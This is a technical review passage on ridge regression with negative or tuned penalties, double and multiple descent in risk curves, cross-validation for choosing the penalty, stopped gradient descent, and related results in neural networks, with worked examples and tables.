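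Without a penalty, the best weights are a compromise between reducing bias and reducing variance. Wu and Xu prove that the inverse signal covariance minimises the bias of the ridgeless fit, while W = Σ minimises its variance by making all the rescaled feature variances equal. In the example, the weights 1/g raise the amplification factor from 2.22 to 2.91, and the weights h lower it to 2. With the optimal λ, this compromise is unnecessary.

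But nobody knows g before fitting the model. Wu and Xu show that, if the weights can depend only on the feature variances, the best choice is the inverse of the average g at each level of h. They suggest approximating that average with a power of h and choosing the power by cross-validation. In their experiments, some powers did better than the ordinary penalty.

### How far a negative penalty can go

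Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints*, identifies a further limit on what a negative λ can achieve in the setting that favours it most, where there are a few strong directions and many equal weak ones. The implicit penalty is T/n, so cancelling it completely would require λ = −T/n. But λ must stay above minus the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of XᵀX/n, and random variation among the weak features makes this eigenvalue smaller than T/n by an amount of order √(Th/n), where h is the variance of a weak direction.

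In Kobak and colleagues' simulation with 1,000 features, the usable range ends where a negative penalty has cancelled about 56% of the implicit one.

Zhao shows that, for Gaussian features and a strong enough signal, the error of ridge regression with any non-negative penalty does not shrink with the ratio of weak to strong variance. With any usable negative penalty, the error is at least of the order of the ratio's square root. Gradient descent on the negatively penalised loss, stopped before it diverges, can use a more negative λ than the ridge formula allows, and its error is of the order of the ratio itself. Ignoring constants, a ratio of 1 to 10,000 gives a lower bound of 0.01 for ridge with a negative penalty and an error of 0.0001 for gradient descent.

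The ridge formula with a negative λ enlarges the coefficients of the weak directions most. The stopped fit does better because gradient descent fits the strong directions first, so stopping it early can leave their coefficients enlarged while those of the weak directions remain shrunk. This resembles the effect of the weighted penalty in the two-variance example. Early stopping does not require knowing the signal covariance, but it relies on the signal being aligned with the strong directions.

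## Does tuning the penalty remove the peaks?

The peaks described so far occur when the penalty is zero or stays fixed while n or p changes. For ridge regression on samples from a single population, choosing the best penalty for each n and p removes the peaks in the large-sample limit. This holds for any feature variances and any signal, but it can fail with very few samples.

### Isotropic features

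Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues proved the simplest case in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*. If the features are isotropic and Gaussian, the expected test risk of optimally tuned ridge regression never increases when a training sample is added. This holds exactly for every sample size n and number of features p.

The proof has three steps. Isotropic Gaussian features look the same after any rotation, so a fixed β has the same expected risk as a β of the same length that points in a random direction. For a random direction, the best penalty is nλ = pσ²/r² at every sample size, and the bias and variance then combine into

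excess risk = σ² E[Σⱼ 1/(sⱼ² + pσ²/r²)],

where the sum runs over all p directions and sⱼ is zero for directions that the samples do not cover. Finally, a new sample x adds xxᵀ to XᵀX, which cannot lower any of its eigenvalues sⱼ². No term in the sum can therefore rise.

Nakkiran and colleagues illustrate the theorem with 500 features. The table gives the large-sample limits for that number of features, with r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25.

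| n | Excess risk, ridgeless | Excess risk, best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 250 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 450 | 2.35 | 0.43 |
| 500 | infinite | 0.39 |
| 550 | 2.50 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 0.083 | 0.075 |

The best nλ is 125 in every row, so a penalty that adds 125 to each eigenvalue of XᵀX never needs retuning. Tuning matters most near the threshold and little far from it.

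They proved a matching result for model size. The inputs have d isotropic Gaussian entries, and the model is fit on only p random projections of them, so the data-generating process stays the same as p grows. The part of the signal that the projections miss acts as extra noise. With d = 500, n = 250 and the same signal and noise, the excess risk at the best penalty is 0.94 for p = 100, 0.84 for p = 250 and 0.64 for p = 500. The ridgeless risk is infinite at p = 250.

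Both results follow from the Bayesian argument for the best penalty. When the direction of β is random, no other weighted sum of the training outcomes predicts better on average than tuned ridge regression. A new sample or projected feature cannot make the best weighted sum predict worse on average, because the weights can be chosen without using it.

### A counterexample with two features

The same paper shows that tuned ridge regression can get worse with more data when the features are not Gaussian. In its counterexample, half the cases have x = (1, 0) and a noiseless outcome of 1. The other half have x = (0, 1) and an outcome that is pure noise, say +10 or −10 with equal probability. A linear model with β = (1, 0) is correct for these data.

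Suppose the analyst can choose the best penalty for each training set. With one sample, the best penalty for a clean case is λ = 0, which gives a perfect fit. The best penalty for a noisy case is infinite, which sets both coefficients to zero and gives an excess risk of 0.5. The average excess risk is 0.25. With two samples, there is an even chance of drawing one case of each type. The same penalty then applies to both features, and the noise is so strong that the best penalty shrinks both coefficients almost to zero, giving an excess risk of 0.495. The average over all training sets rises to 0.37.

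In a modified version, the excess risk can rise with n even if the penalty may depend only on n. Suppose the noisy feature appears in 1% of cases, with noise of variance 1,000. With the best penalty for each n, the excess risk rises from 0.10 with one sample to 0.13 with two, because the second sample nearly doubles the chance of a noisy case in the training set.

The earlier proof fails here because the noise variance depends on the features and the signal lies along only one of them. Non-Gaussian features are not enough to break it. If every sample has the same noise variance and the signal has no preferred direction, the excess risk at the best penalty is

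σ² E[tr(Σ(XᵀX + (pσ²/‖β‖²)I)⁻¹)]

for any distribution of the features. A new sample can only lower this. The formula even covers pooled data, where some samples do not vary along some directions. It is a case of a general rule that Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, recall: if the prior is correct, a Bayes-optimal method improves with more data on average over that prior.

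### Any covariance and any signal

Wu and Xu extended the isotropic result to general feature covariances, again for a signal with no preferred direction. They proved that the limiting test risk at the best penalty rises with γ throughout, including across the interpolation threshold. Their proof uses the explicit formula for the best λ. Most other signals have no such formula, so they left those for future work.

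Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, solved the problem without finding the best λ. Their proof uses a different estimator, the average of the ridgeless fits to all subsamples of k training cases.

1. For a fixed k, the limiting risk of this average falls as n grows. Subsamples of the same size overlap less when they come from a larger data set, so averaging removes more of their error.
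2. A larger n also allows more choices of k. The risk at the best k therefore falls as n grows.
3. In the limit, averaging over subsamples of size k gives the same risk as ridge regression on all the data with λ = κ(1 − k/n), where κ is the effective penalty of a ridgeless fit to k samples. The best average and the best ridge fit with λ ≥ 0 therefore have the same risk, and the second must fall with n too.

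In the table's example with n = p = 500, the best λ is 125/500 = 0.25, which corresponds to averaging ridgeless fits, each to about 305 of the 500 samples.

In the theorem, n and p grow with p/n approaching γ, and the limiting test risk, minimised over λ ≥ 0, never falls as γ rises. The comparison across γ holds fixed the spread of feature variances, the length of β, its distribution over the principal directions, and the variance that a linear model cannot explain. The features must be linear mixtures of independent variables with finite moments of order slightly above four, and the feature variances must stay between two positive constants. The outcome may depend on the features in any way, and β gives its best linear approximation.

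The theorem does not guarantee that the next sample will help for a particular data set, or even on average at a given finite n. It is therefore compatible with the counterexample, which has one or two samples and features that are not mixtures of independent variables. Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that the risk is monotone for general covariances, and Patil and Du settle the conjecture only in the proportional limit.

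Patil and colleagues then allowed the test distribution to differ from the training distribution and the penalty to be negative. The best limiting risk still never falls as γ rises, for any change in the test covariance or the coefficients. Their plots show the same pattern when the penalty must be at least some chosen value. In their MNIST experiment, the risk at the best penalty fell on all five test sets as the training set grew from 25 to 200 images.

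These theorems all compare the lowest risk at each γ, so they assume the analyst knows the best λ. They do not show that the curve stays monotone when the analyst estimates λ from the training data.

### One penalty for the whole curve

With a fixed λ, the peak can remain even for isotropic features. For these features, the bias rises steadily with γ, while the variance rises until γ = 1 + λ and then falls. The published theorem of Patil and colleagues has these two shapes the wrong way round. If the noise is strong enough, the total risk also falls past its peak. For σ² = r² = 1 and λ = 0.1, the excess risk is 1.10 at γ = 3 and 1.35 at γ = 1.1, so nearly tripling the sample size makes the model worse.

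A covariance with two scales produces two peaks that require very different penalties. The earlier example had 100 features of variance 1 and 100 of variance 0.001. The table gives the noise part of the excess risk for σ² = 1.

| n | λ = 0 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 15.8 | 10.8 | 1.1 |
| 133 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 200 | infinite | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

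A penalty of 0.001 removes the peak at n = 200 because it is as large as the variance of the weak features that cause the peak. The same penalty barely lowers the peak at n = 100, where the weak features already act as a penalty of 0.001, so adding it only doubles the total. A penalty of 0.1 flattens both peaks, but at n = 200 it also shrinks the weak coefficients to less than 1% of their true size.

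That loss matters if the outcome depends on the weak features. Suppose the strong and weak halves each carry a signal variance of 1, and σ² is 0.1. By the formula of Wu and Xu, the best λ is about 1.1 at n = 100 and about 0.00003 at n = 300, with test risks of 1.7 and 0.28. Using the larger penalty at n = 300 raises the risk to 1.5, and using the smaller one at n = 100 raises it to 17. The risk curve is monotone only because the penalty can change by a factor of more than 30,000 between the two sample sizes.

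Even a poorly chosen positive penalty protects against unlucky training sets. *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (2026) studies the probability that the risk exceeds its typical value by a fixed amount when the data are Gaussian. For the ridgeless estimator, one eigenvalue close to zero is enough to cause this, and the probability shrinks roughly like e^(−cn log n) for some constant c. With a fixed positive λ, the whole spectrum has to shift, and the probability shrinks like e^(−cn²).

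### Two dips in the penalty curve

The risk can also have two minima when n and p stay fixed and only λ varies. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Regularization-wise double descent*, analysed this for linear regression with many more samples than features. In that case the excess risk is approximately

Σⱼ [hⱼβⱼ²λ² + (σ²/n)hⱼ²]/(hⱼ + λ)²,

where hⱼ is the variance of feature j and βⱼ is its coefficient. The first term in the bracket is the bias from shrinking the coefficient, and the second is its noise. Each feature contributes a U-shaped curve in λ, with its minimum at

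λ = σ²/(nβⱼ²).

When the coefficients differ, the minima are in different places, and the sum can have two dips. These dips do not depend on the amplification factor 1/(1 − A) that produces the peaks along n and p. That factor is close to 1 when there are far more samples than features.

The paper's example has two features, with standard deviations 1 and 0.15 and coefficients 1.5 and 10, so each contributes a signal variance of 2.25. If σ²/n is also 2.25, the excess risk from the first feature is lowest at λ = 1 and that from the second at λ = 0.0225. The total excess risk is about 3.27 near λ = 0.8, rises to 3.48 at λ = 0.15, and falls back to 3.27 near λ = 0.03.

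Features with different scales don't always produce double descent, although Yilmaz and Heckel write that they do. If σ²/n falls from 2.25 to 1.5, the same two features give a curve with a single dip. If the coefficients are equal, all the minima coincide, whatever the scales. The example also needs very strong noise. With 100 samples, σ²/n = 2.25 means a noise variance of 225, which is 50 times the signal variance.

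Giving each feature its own penalty, σ²/(nβⱼ²), removes the second dip. In the example, this lowers the excess risk to 2.25, well below either dip. These penalties match the weights 1/g of Wu and Xu and also require knowing the coefficients in advance. In a two-layer ReLU network, where no formula was available, Yilmaz and Heckel tuned each layer's penalty separately. A larger penalty on the second layer removed the double descent and improved the best result.

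*Spectral Regularization Beyond Ridge Regression* (2026) studies a family of shrinkage rules with a second tuning parameter η, where η = 1 gives ridge regression. For almost every signal, moving η slightly away from 1 in the right direction lowers the risk below that of the best ridge fit. Tuned ridge regression can therefore have a monotone risk curve without being the best method at any point on it.

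Tuning is also harder when the curve has two dips. The monotonicity theorems refer to the lowest point of the whole curve, and a search that stops at the first minimum may miss it.

### Monotone risk without a ridge penalty

Methods other than ridge regression can also get worse with more data. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, contains examples from curated real data sets. Many of these methods have no single parameter comparable to λ.

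*Mitigating multiple descents* (Patil, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2022) gives a procedure that automates the remedy of discarding samples near a peak and works with almost any prediction method. The analyst sets aside a small validation set, fits the method to subsamples of many sizes, and picks the size with the lowest validation error. In the proportional limit, the resulting risk is no higher than the original method's risk at any smaller sample size.

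In the example with 500 features, the ridgeless risk reaches 0.75 at n = 250 and returns to that level only at n = 667. The procedure, with a single subsample of each size, holds the risk at 0.75 between those points. This removes the peak, but more than 400 extra samples do nothing to lower the risk. A second version, which fits the method again to the errors of the first fit, can bring the risk strictly below 0.75 in this range.

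Averaging over many subsamples helps more. At n = 500, one ridgeless fit to 305 samples has an excess risk of 0.78, while the average over all subsamples of that size has 0.39, the same as the best ridge fit. Patil, Kuchibhotla and colleagues saw this improvement in simulations, especially near the threshold, but did not explain it. *Bagging in overparameterized learning* (2022) later gave a theory for ridge and ridgeless fits, comparing overlapping subsamples with disjoint ones. Disjoint subsamples share no noise, but there are few of them. In the example, averaging the fits to two disjoint halves of the data gives 0.50.

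Averaging ridgeless fits over subsamples cannot replace a negative penalty. Subsampling always adds shrinkage, so when p exceeds n and the best λ is negative, the average has a higher risk than the best ridge fit. Patil and colleagues proved that the average matches the best ridge fit in this regime only if the individual fits use a negative penalty.

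## How is a negative penalty chosen and applied?

Analysts have to estimate the best λ from the training data, usually by cross-validation. Cross-validation also works for negative penalties, as long as the search stays away from the lower end of the usable range.

### Scoring a penalty by leaving samples out

Leave-one-out cross-validation fits the model n times, each time without one sample, and averages the squared errors on the omitted samples. For ridge regression one fit is enough. Let

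L = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

be the matrix that turns the outcomes y into fitted values. Its diagonal entry Lᵢᵢ is the weight of sample i's own outcome in its fitted value. The error on sample i when the fit omits it equals the ordinary residual divided by 1 − Lᵢᵢ, so the score is

loo(λ) = (1/n) Σᵢ [(yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ̂)/(1 − Lᵢᵢ)]².

Generalised cross-validation (GCV) replaces each Lᵢᵢ with their average, tr(L)/n.

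At λ = 0 with p above n, both formulas give 0/0. The fit reproduces every training outcome, so the residuals are zero, and L is the identity matrix, so the denominators are zero too. The ratio still has a limit. Write K = XXᵀ/n. Then I − L = λ(K + λI)⁻¹, and the factor λ appears in both the residual and the denominator. After cancelling it,

gcv(λ) = (1/n) yᵀ(K + λI)⁻²y / [tr((K + λI)⁻¹)/n]².

This form works when λ is zero or negative. The leave-one-out error on sample i is entry i of (K + λI)⁻¹y divided by diagonal entry i of (K + λI)⁻¹.

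The GCV denominator also estimates the effective penalty κ. Dividing the equation for κ by κ shows that 1 − tr(L)/n is close to λ/κ, so κ is approximately the harmonic mean of the eigenvalues of K + λI. An analyst can therefore estimate a data set's implicit penalty, the value of κ at λ = 0, without the outcomes. GCV divides the training error by approximately (λ/κ)². As λ approaches zero, the training error vanishes at the same rate, so the ratio remains informative about test risk.

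### How closely the scores follow the test risk

Patil, Wei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Uniform Consistency of Cross-Validation Estimators for High-Dimensional Ridge Regression* that the difference between the GCV score and the test risk goes to zero as n and p grow in proportion. The convergence is uniform over any closed interval of penalties above −(√γ − 1)² times the smallest feature variance, so the penalty with the lowest score has, in the limit, the lowest test risk in the interval. This holds for almost every sequence of training sets, not only on average. Earlier, Hastie and colleagues proved the result for isotropic features and a signal with a random direction, where the best penalty is always positive. The 2021 theorem assumes a linear model with independent noise, but allows any covariance with variances between two positive constants and any β of bounded length.

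One example uses 6,000 samples and 12,000 features, where the correlation between two features falls by a factor of four for each position separating them. The best λ is negative when the signal lies along the strongest principal direction and positive when it lies along the weakest. In each case, both scores follow the test risk closely over the whole plotted range.

Shinkyu (2026), in *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression*, extended the theorem to outcomes that are not exactly linear in the features. The extension is mild, because the variance that the best linear approximation leaves unexplained, apart from label noise, must go to zero as the problem grows. Patil, Rinaldo and Tibshirani (2022), in *Estimating Functionals of the Out-of-Sample Error Distribution in High-Dimensional Ridge Regression*, had already dropped the linear model, but they needed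 outcomes with bounded moments of order above four. Shinkyu needs only a bounded second moment, which allows outcomes that the earlier condition excludes, such as one that jumps by p with probability 1/p³.

Shinkyu's simulations are more useful to a practitioner. They repeat the design of Kobak and colleagues, in which one strong direction carries all the signal, for n = 100 and up to 4,000 features. The table shows averages over 100 training sets for linear outcomes with noise variance 1. The "best" λ has the lowest error on the test data.

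| p/n | λ chosen by GCV | Best λ | Test risk, GCV | Test risk, best λ | Test risk, ridgeless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.528 | 1.394 | 11.046 |
| 5 | 1.71 | 1.90 | 1.267 | 1.248 | 1.333 |
| 20 | −0.72 | −0.77 | 1.142 | 1.136 | 1.141 |
| 40 | −4.53 | −4.98 | 1.118 | 1.116 | 1.129 |

GCV selects a penalty with the right sign and roughly the right size. This penalty barely lowers the test risk at p/n = 20, but at p/n = 40 it lowers the total test risk by 1% and the excess risk by about 9%. Shinkyu's search interval stopped at λ = −5.67 for p/n = 40. The best value is near −9 according to Wu and Xu's formula, but the shorter interval raises the test risk by only about 0.002.

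### What goes wrong near the edge

Suppose there are two training samples, x₁ = (3, 1, 0) and x₂ = (3, 0, 1), whose features have variances 9, 1 and 1. The true coefficients are (1, 0, 0), and noise of ±0.1 makes the outcomes 3.1 and 2.9. The eigenvalues of XXᵀ are 19 and 1, so nλ must stay above −1.

| nλ | Second coefficient (true value 0) | Excess risk | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
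| 1 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.095 | 0.13 |
| −0.5 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.063 |
| −0.9 | 1.17 | 2.1 | 0.041 |
| −0.99 | 10.2 | 200 | 0.040 |

Near the edge, the coefficients and the excess risk grow very large while the score keeps falling, so an analyst who searched all the way to the edge would pick the worst penalty in the table. GCV gives the same numbers here because the two samples have equal leverage.

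The small eigenvalue exists only because the two samples are so similar. When the fit omits either sample, the remaining one has squared length 10, so the formula does not break down until nλ reaches −10. The leave-one-out fits therefore stay far from instability at penalties that make the final fit unstable. The same happens in larger problems because, when p exceeds n, removing a sample cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ.

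In general, the GCV score at the edge equals nz², where z is the component of y along the weakest pattern uⱼ. This is large on average when n is large, consistent with Patil and colleagues' remark that the score and the risk both go to infinity at the end of their range. But it can be small for a single data set. If z is roughly normal and there are 100 samples, the score at the edge falls below the variance of z in about 8% of training sets. The search should stop short of the edge, because the theorem only covers intervals that do.

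### A procedure

With p above n, one eigendecomposition is enough for the whole search.

1. Compute the eigenvalues μⱼ and eigenvectors uⱼ of XXᵀ/n, and set zⱼ = uⱼᵀy. If the features and outcomes have been centred, one eigenvalue is zero. Leave it out of every sum below.
2. List candidate penalties from −μmin/2 upwards, where μmin is the smallest remaining eigenvalue. Space them evenly below zero, include zero itself, and space them logarithmically above it.
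3. Score each candidate with gcv(λ) = n Σⱼ zⱼ²/(μⱼ + λ)² / [Σⱼ 1/(μⱼ + λ)]².
4. Take the candidate with the lowest score on the whole list, since the curve can have two dips.
5. Compute the coefficients as β̂ = (1/n) Xᵀ Σⱼ uⱼzⱼ/(μⱼ + λ).

After the first step, evaluating each candidate penalty takes only about n operations. When p is less than n, the list of candidates can start at zero unless the test cases follow a different relation from the training cases.

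The limit of −μmin/2 is a judgement. Compared with the ridgeless fit, a penalty at this limit doubles the coefficient along the weakest direction and quadruples its noise variance. At 80% of the way to the edge, −μmin, the noise variance is 25 times its ridgeless value. In Kim and Oh's 12-feature example, the test error was 1.5% above its ridgeless value a quarter of the way to the edge and 16% above it at 60%. Half the range is also enough to reach the best penalty in Kobak and colleagues' simulation with 1,000 features. Zhao excludes only candidates within about 10⁻⁸ of the edge, which guards against division by a number close to zero but not against noise.

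If the lowest score is at the lower limit for the penalty, an independent validation set is safer than cross-validation. It measures the error of the final fit itself, so that error will be large if the fit becomes unstable.

Common software does not offer a search over negative penalties. The ridge routine in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, accepts only non-negative penalties, and its default, as Timmermans and Alvarez confirmed, adds 1 to the diagonal of XᵀX whatever the scale of the data. One practical reason for the restriction is that, when p exceeds n, a solver that works by minimising the penalised loss diverges if λ is negative. The lower limit on λ also changes from one training set to the next, so no fixed list of negative values is safe. The usual grids are also logarithmic, so they cannot include negative values.

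### Computing the penalty without a search

Timmermans and Alvarez propose calculating the penalty directly. They start from the equation for the best nλ when the test inputs equal the training inputs, which has the penalty on both sides. They insert a starting value on the right, compute a new penalty, and repeat until it stops changing. They prove that this converges if the noise is small enough.

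The equation requires β and σ², which the analyst has to estimate. A preliminary ridge fit gives an estimate of β. When p < n, the analyst estimates σ² from the residuals of that fit and adjusts the estimate upward, because the model has fitted some of the noise. When p > n, the residuals are of little use, so the analyst uses twofold cross-validation instead.

The tests use synthetic data with p/n up to 2. With 450 features, 500 samples, noise variance 1 and a "spiked" covariance, the new method had a median test error of about 1.23, compared with 1.18 for the best penalty and about 2.5 for the default penalty of 1. The formula pσ²/‖β‖², with the same estimates of β and σ², had an error of about 1.55. It would have been nearly optimal with the true values, but the preliminary fit overestimated the length of β by a factor of more than five. With 20 samples, the formula did slightly better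 than the new method.

The default is a weak baseline, since the best nλ in this example was about 450. The experiments also include no comparison with GCV. The iteration quickly finds a positive penalty when p is below n or moderately above it. It cannot return a negative penalty, so it is unsuitable for strongly aligned signals with p far above n.

### Correcting a penalty that is already too large

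Kim and Oh choose their adjustment with a different score,

‖y − ŷ‖²/n + 2σ² tr(L)/n − σ²,

where ŷ holds the fitted values. If σ² is known, this is an unbiased estimate of the error at the training inputs. Their adjustment is relative to a positive baseline penalty, and they restrict the candidates so that the total stays above zero.

Searching over both signs of the adjustment gave a lower test error than searching over only non-negative values in one of four synthetic settings. In that setting, with the signal in weak directions, low noise and a baseline of 0.2, the wider search chose a negative adjustment every time and reduced the test error from 0.060 to 0.031. In the other three settings it did slightly worse, by about 1% or less.

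Another experiment used features from real regression data sets, compressed to a few principal components, with artificially generated outcomes. The wider search lowered the root-mean-square error by 7% when the signal was in strong directions and the noise was high, and by 50% when the signal was in weak directions and the noise was low. It did better in 82% to 100% of the repetitions.

These gains provide little evidence about negative λ. The restricted search could not go below the baseline, so it applied too much shrinkage. An ordinary ridge search that started near zero would have included the same winning fits. The score is also unsuitable for finding a penalty below zero, because it estimates the error at the training inputs, where the best penalty is always positive.

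### Stopping before the blow-up

Zhao's method, negative-shifted gradient descent, does use negative penalties. It starts from zero coefficients and repeats the update

β̂ ← β̂ + (step size) × [Xᵀ(y − Xβ̂)/n + νβ̂].

The first term in the bracket is ordinary gradient descent, and the second, with ν > 0, pushes the coefficients away from zero. For small steps and total time t, the coefficient along a direction with sample eigenvalue μ is its ridgeless value multiplied by

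[μ/(μ − ν)] × [1 − e^(−(μ − ν)t)].

As t grows, this factor approaches the ridge factor for λ = −ν if μ is above ν, and grows without limit otherwise. At any finite t, it is finite for every μ and equals νt at μ = ν, so ν can be well beyond the edge that limits the ridge formula. The factor exceeds 1 only if t is larger than log(μ/ν)/(μ − ν). This threshold decreases as μ increases, so stopping at the right time stretches the strong directions and leaves the weak ones shrunk.

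In the common-spike model, a few strong directions share the same variance h and carry all the signal, while a very large number of weak ones together act as an implicit penalty a. The strong sample eigenvalues are near a + h and the weak ones near a. The ridgeless fit recovers a fraction h/(h + a) of each strong coefficient, so multiplying the fitted coefficient by (h + a)/h corrects it perfectly. Zhao sets ν = a + h and t = 1/h, which gives this factor. The table uses h = 1 and a = 0.25.

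| Fit | Factor on strong directions | Strong coefficient recovered | Factor on weak directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridgeless | 1 | 80% | 1 |
| Ridge, λ = −0.1 | 1.09 | 87% | 1.67 |
| Ridge, λ = −0.2 | 1.19 | 95% | 5 |
| Stopped descent, ν = 1.25, t = 1 | 1.25 | 100% | 0.43 |

Ridge regression would need λ = −0.25 to recover the strong coefficients fully, but at that value its factor on the weak directions is infinite. A negative λ always stretches the weak directions most, whereas stopped descent does not. If the implicit penalty is as large as the strong variance, stopped descent's factor rises to 1.72 on the weak directions but is 2 on the strong ones.

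Zhao simulated this model with up to 380 samples, three strong directions and, at the largest size, about 30,000 weak features. There the best negative ridge penalty had 4.1 times the excess risk of stopped descent, and the best positive shrinkage had 10.6 times. When the three strong directions had different variances, the ratios were 1.9 and 6.1. Stopped descent loses its advantage when the implicit penalty exceeds all the strong variances, because no choice of factors then helps much.

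The common-spike model makes the method look better than it is in one respect. Zhao acknowledges that a single large step of ordinary gradient descent, with no negative shift, gives the same guarantee, and so does multiplying the ridgeless fit by a constant. With unequal strong variances, the best constant multiple had 1.7 times the excess risk of stopped descent, so the shape of the correction matters there. Zhao leaves open how the method compares with ordinary gradient descent with large steps.

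The method also requires choosing ν and the stopping time, which Zhao does using independent validation data. In the simulation with 380 training samples, the validation set had 400. An analyst with 780 samples would normally train on most of them, but the experiments do not compare the method with that approach.

### How much is there to gain on real data?

Very little of this evidence uses real outcomes. The two experiments on handwritten digits, by Kobak and colleagues and by Patil, Du and Tibshirani, picked the penalty with the lowest test error, so neither shows what an analyst would gain by choosing λ from the training data. The cross-validation papers and the papers on newer methods all use simulated outcomes.

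Zhao's broader simulation compares ridge regression restricted to λ ≤ 0 with ridge restricted to λ ≥ 0 in 16 settings, each with 100 training samples and 500 or 1,000 features. It uses a validation set of 500 to choose every penalty. The negative range had a lower test error in 12 settings, reducing root-mean-square error by 0.2% to 17%. In the other four, where the feature variances fell fastest, it did worse by up to 4%. Stopped descent had the lowest error in all 16. The conditions were favourable to a negative penalty, with low noise and the signal concentrated in the strong directions in every setting, so 12 out of 16 is not an estimate of how often real data sets would benefit.

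Searching for a negative penalty adds little test risk if the search stops well short of the edge. Shinkyu's simulations with at least ten features per sample used a noise variance of 1 and included two kinds of nonlinear outcome. In these simulations, the test risk after GCV tuning ranged from 0.003 above that of the ridgeless fit to 0.011 below it.

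## Do extra peaks and negative penalties occur in neural networks?

In linear regression, random-feature models and kernel regression, training only chooses the coefficients of fixed features. Training a neural network also changes the features. Extra peaks appear in some trained networks, most clearly in small ones. There is much less evidence for negative penalties, partly because the penalised loss of an ordinary network has no minimum when the penalty is negative.

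### The single peak in trained networks

The standard study of double descent in deep networks is *Deep double descent* (2019), by Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues. According to *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026), the test loss in that study peaked as network width, training time or the number of training samples varied. The peak grew taller with label noise, the share of training images labeled with the wrong class, according to *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025).

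Later experiments agree about the role of noise. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) trained fully connected networks of increasing width on the MNIST digits. With correct labels, test error only fell as the networks grew, but with wrong labels it peaked near the interpolation threshold. A five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, had a peak even with correct labels. In the linear theory, signal that a model cannot express acts like label noise. This may explain the difference, since a small network probably misses more of the structure in photographs than in digits.

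Wilson shows a peak over width for ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image network, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

### Two peaks in small networks

D'Ascoli and colleagues tested whether networks that train all their weights show the two peaks they had predicted for random-feature models, one at n = d and another at n = p. The inputs were vectors of 196 independent normal numbers. The outcomes were the outputs of a "teacher", an untrained ReLU network with three layers of weights and 100 units per layer, plus noise with variance 5 (a nominal signal-to-noise ratio of 0.2). The "student" networks also had three layers of weights but used tanh units. The researchers trained them on squared error for 1,000 steps, using the whole training set at each step. They measured test loss on 10,000 new cases and averaged it over 10 runs with different starting weights.

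Across a grid of network sizes and sample sizes, the loss was high along two lines, n = d and n = p, as in the random-feature model. For example, a student with 10 units in each hidden layer has about 2,100 parameters, so its peaks should be near 196 and 2,100 samples. With ReLU students, both peaks remained, but the one at n = d was much weaker. The random-feature theory predicts this because ReLU is less linear than tanh.

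Weight decay, the usual network counterpart of a ridge penalty, shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A weight decay of 0.05 and averaging the predictions of 10 networks each weakened the peak at n = p much more than the peak at n = d. The peak at n = d formed first, as expected from the earlier eigenvalue argument.

The linear theory gives a rough scale for these effects. With a step size of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9, which carries part of each step into the next, 1,000 steps are equivalent to about 100 units of gradient-flow time. If the network behaved like a linear model, a direction with an eigenvalue of about 0.01 would still be only partly fitted at the end. A penalty of 0.05 would suppress such a direction almost entirely but barely affect directions with eigenvalues near 1.

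Adlam and Pennington trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units by gradient descent, on 6,000 samples with 750 inputs each and clean labels. Averaged over 20 trials, the test error peaked near the interpolation threshold, at about 8 units, and had a second, lower bump near 6,000 units. A network of that width has about 4.5 million parameters, or roughly 750 per sample. Their tangent-kernel theory predicts the second bump at this width.

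In these two experiments, trained networks come closest to matching the theory of multiple descent. Both experiments use Gaussian inputs, fully connected networks with at most two hidden layers, and squared error, all of which favour a match. The two-peaked curve of d'Ascoli and colleagues also requires noise much stronger than the signal.

The results on image data are weaker. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) varied the width of one-hidden-layer ReLU networks from 2 to 10,000 units, for MNIST training sets of several sizes. Once a network was wide enough to fit its training set, the test error fell steadily as width increased. For training sets smaller than 10,000 images, these widths include the one at which Adlam and Pennington found their second bump. However, a small bump could easily disappear in this experiment because the labels were clean,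 the task was easy, and the paper measured error rate instead of squared error.

### Other curves with several descents

Autoencoders are networks that learn to reproduce their input, usually by minimising squared error. *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2024) reports several descents over model size, and double descent over training time and sample size. Lupidi and colleagues had argued a year earlier that autoencoders show no double descent over model size, so the result depends on the architecture, the data or the noise.

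*Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (2022) found that, with enough label noise, the test loss of image classifiers falls after the usual peak and then rises again as the network grows wider, which the paper calls a "final ascent". On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, the curve showed ordinary double descent at a weight decay of 0.0005 and a final ascent at 0.001. More training data weakened the effect.

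Isotropic linear regression has a similar late rise, but bias causes it. The paper attributes the late rise in the networks to variance, which rises, falls and rises again as width increases.

Test error can also fall, rise and fall again over training time. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) shows this for a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. It explains the curve as a sum of U-shaped error curves from different parts of the model, which reach their minima at different training times. Yilmaz and Heckel later used the same kind of explanation for the ridge penalty. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (Stephenson, 2021) attributes the second descent to features in the data that are informative but slow to learn. Removing those features from the input removed the second descent but made the predictions worse. Changing the training dynamics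 also removed it, and the predictions were as good as before or better.

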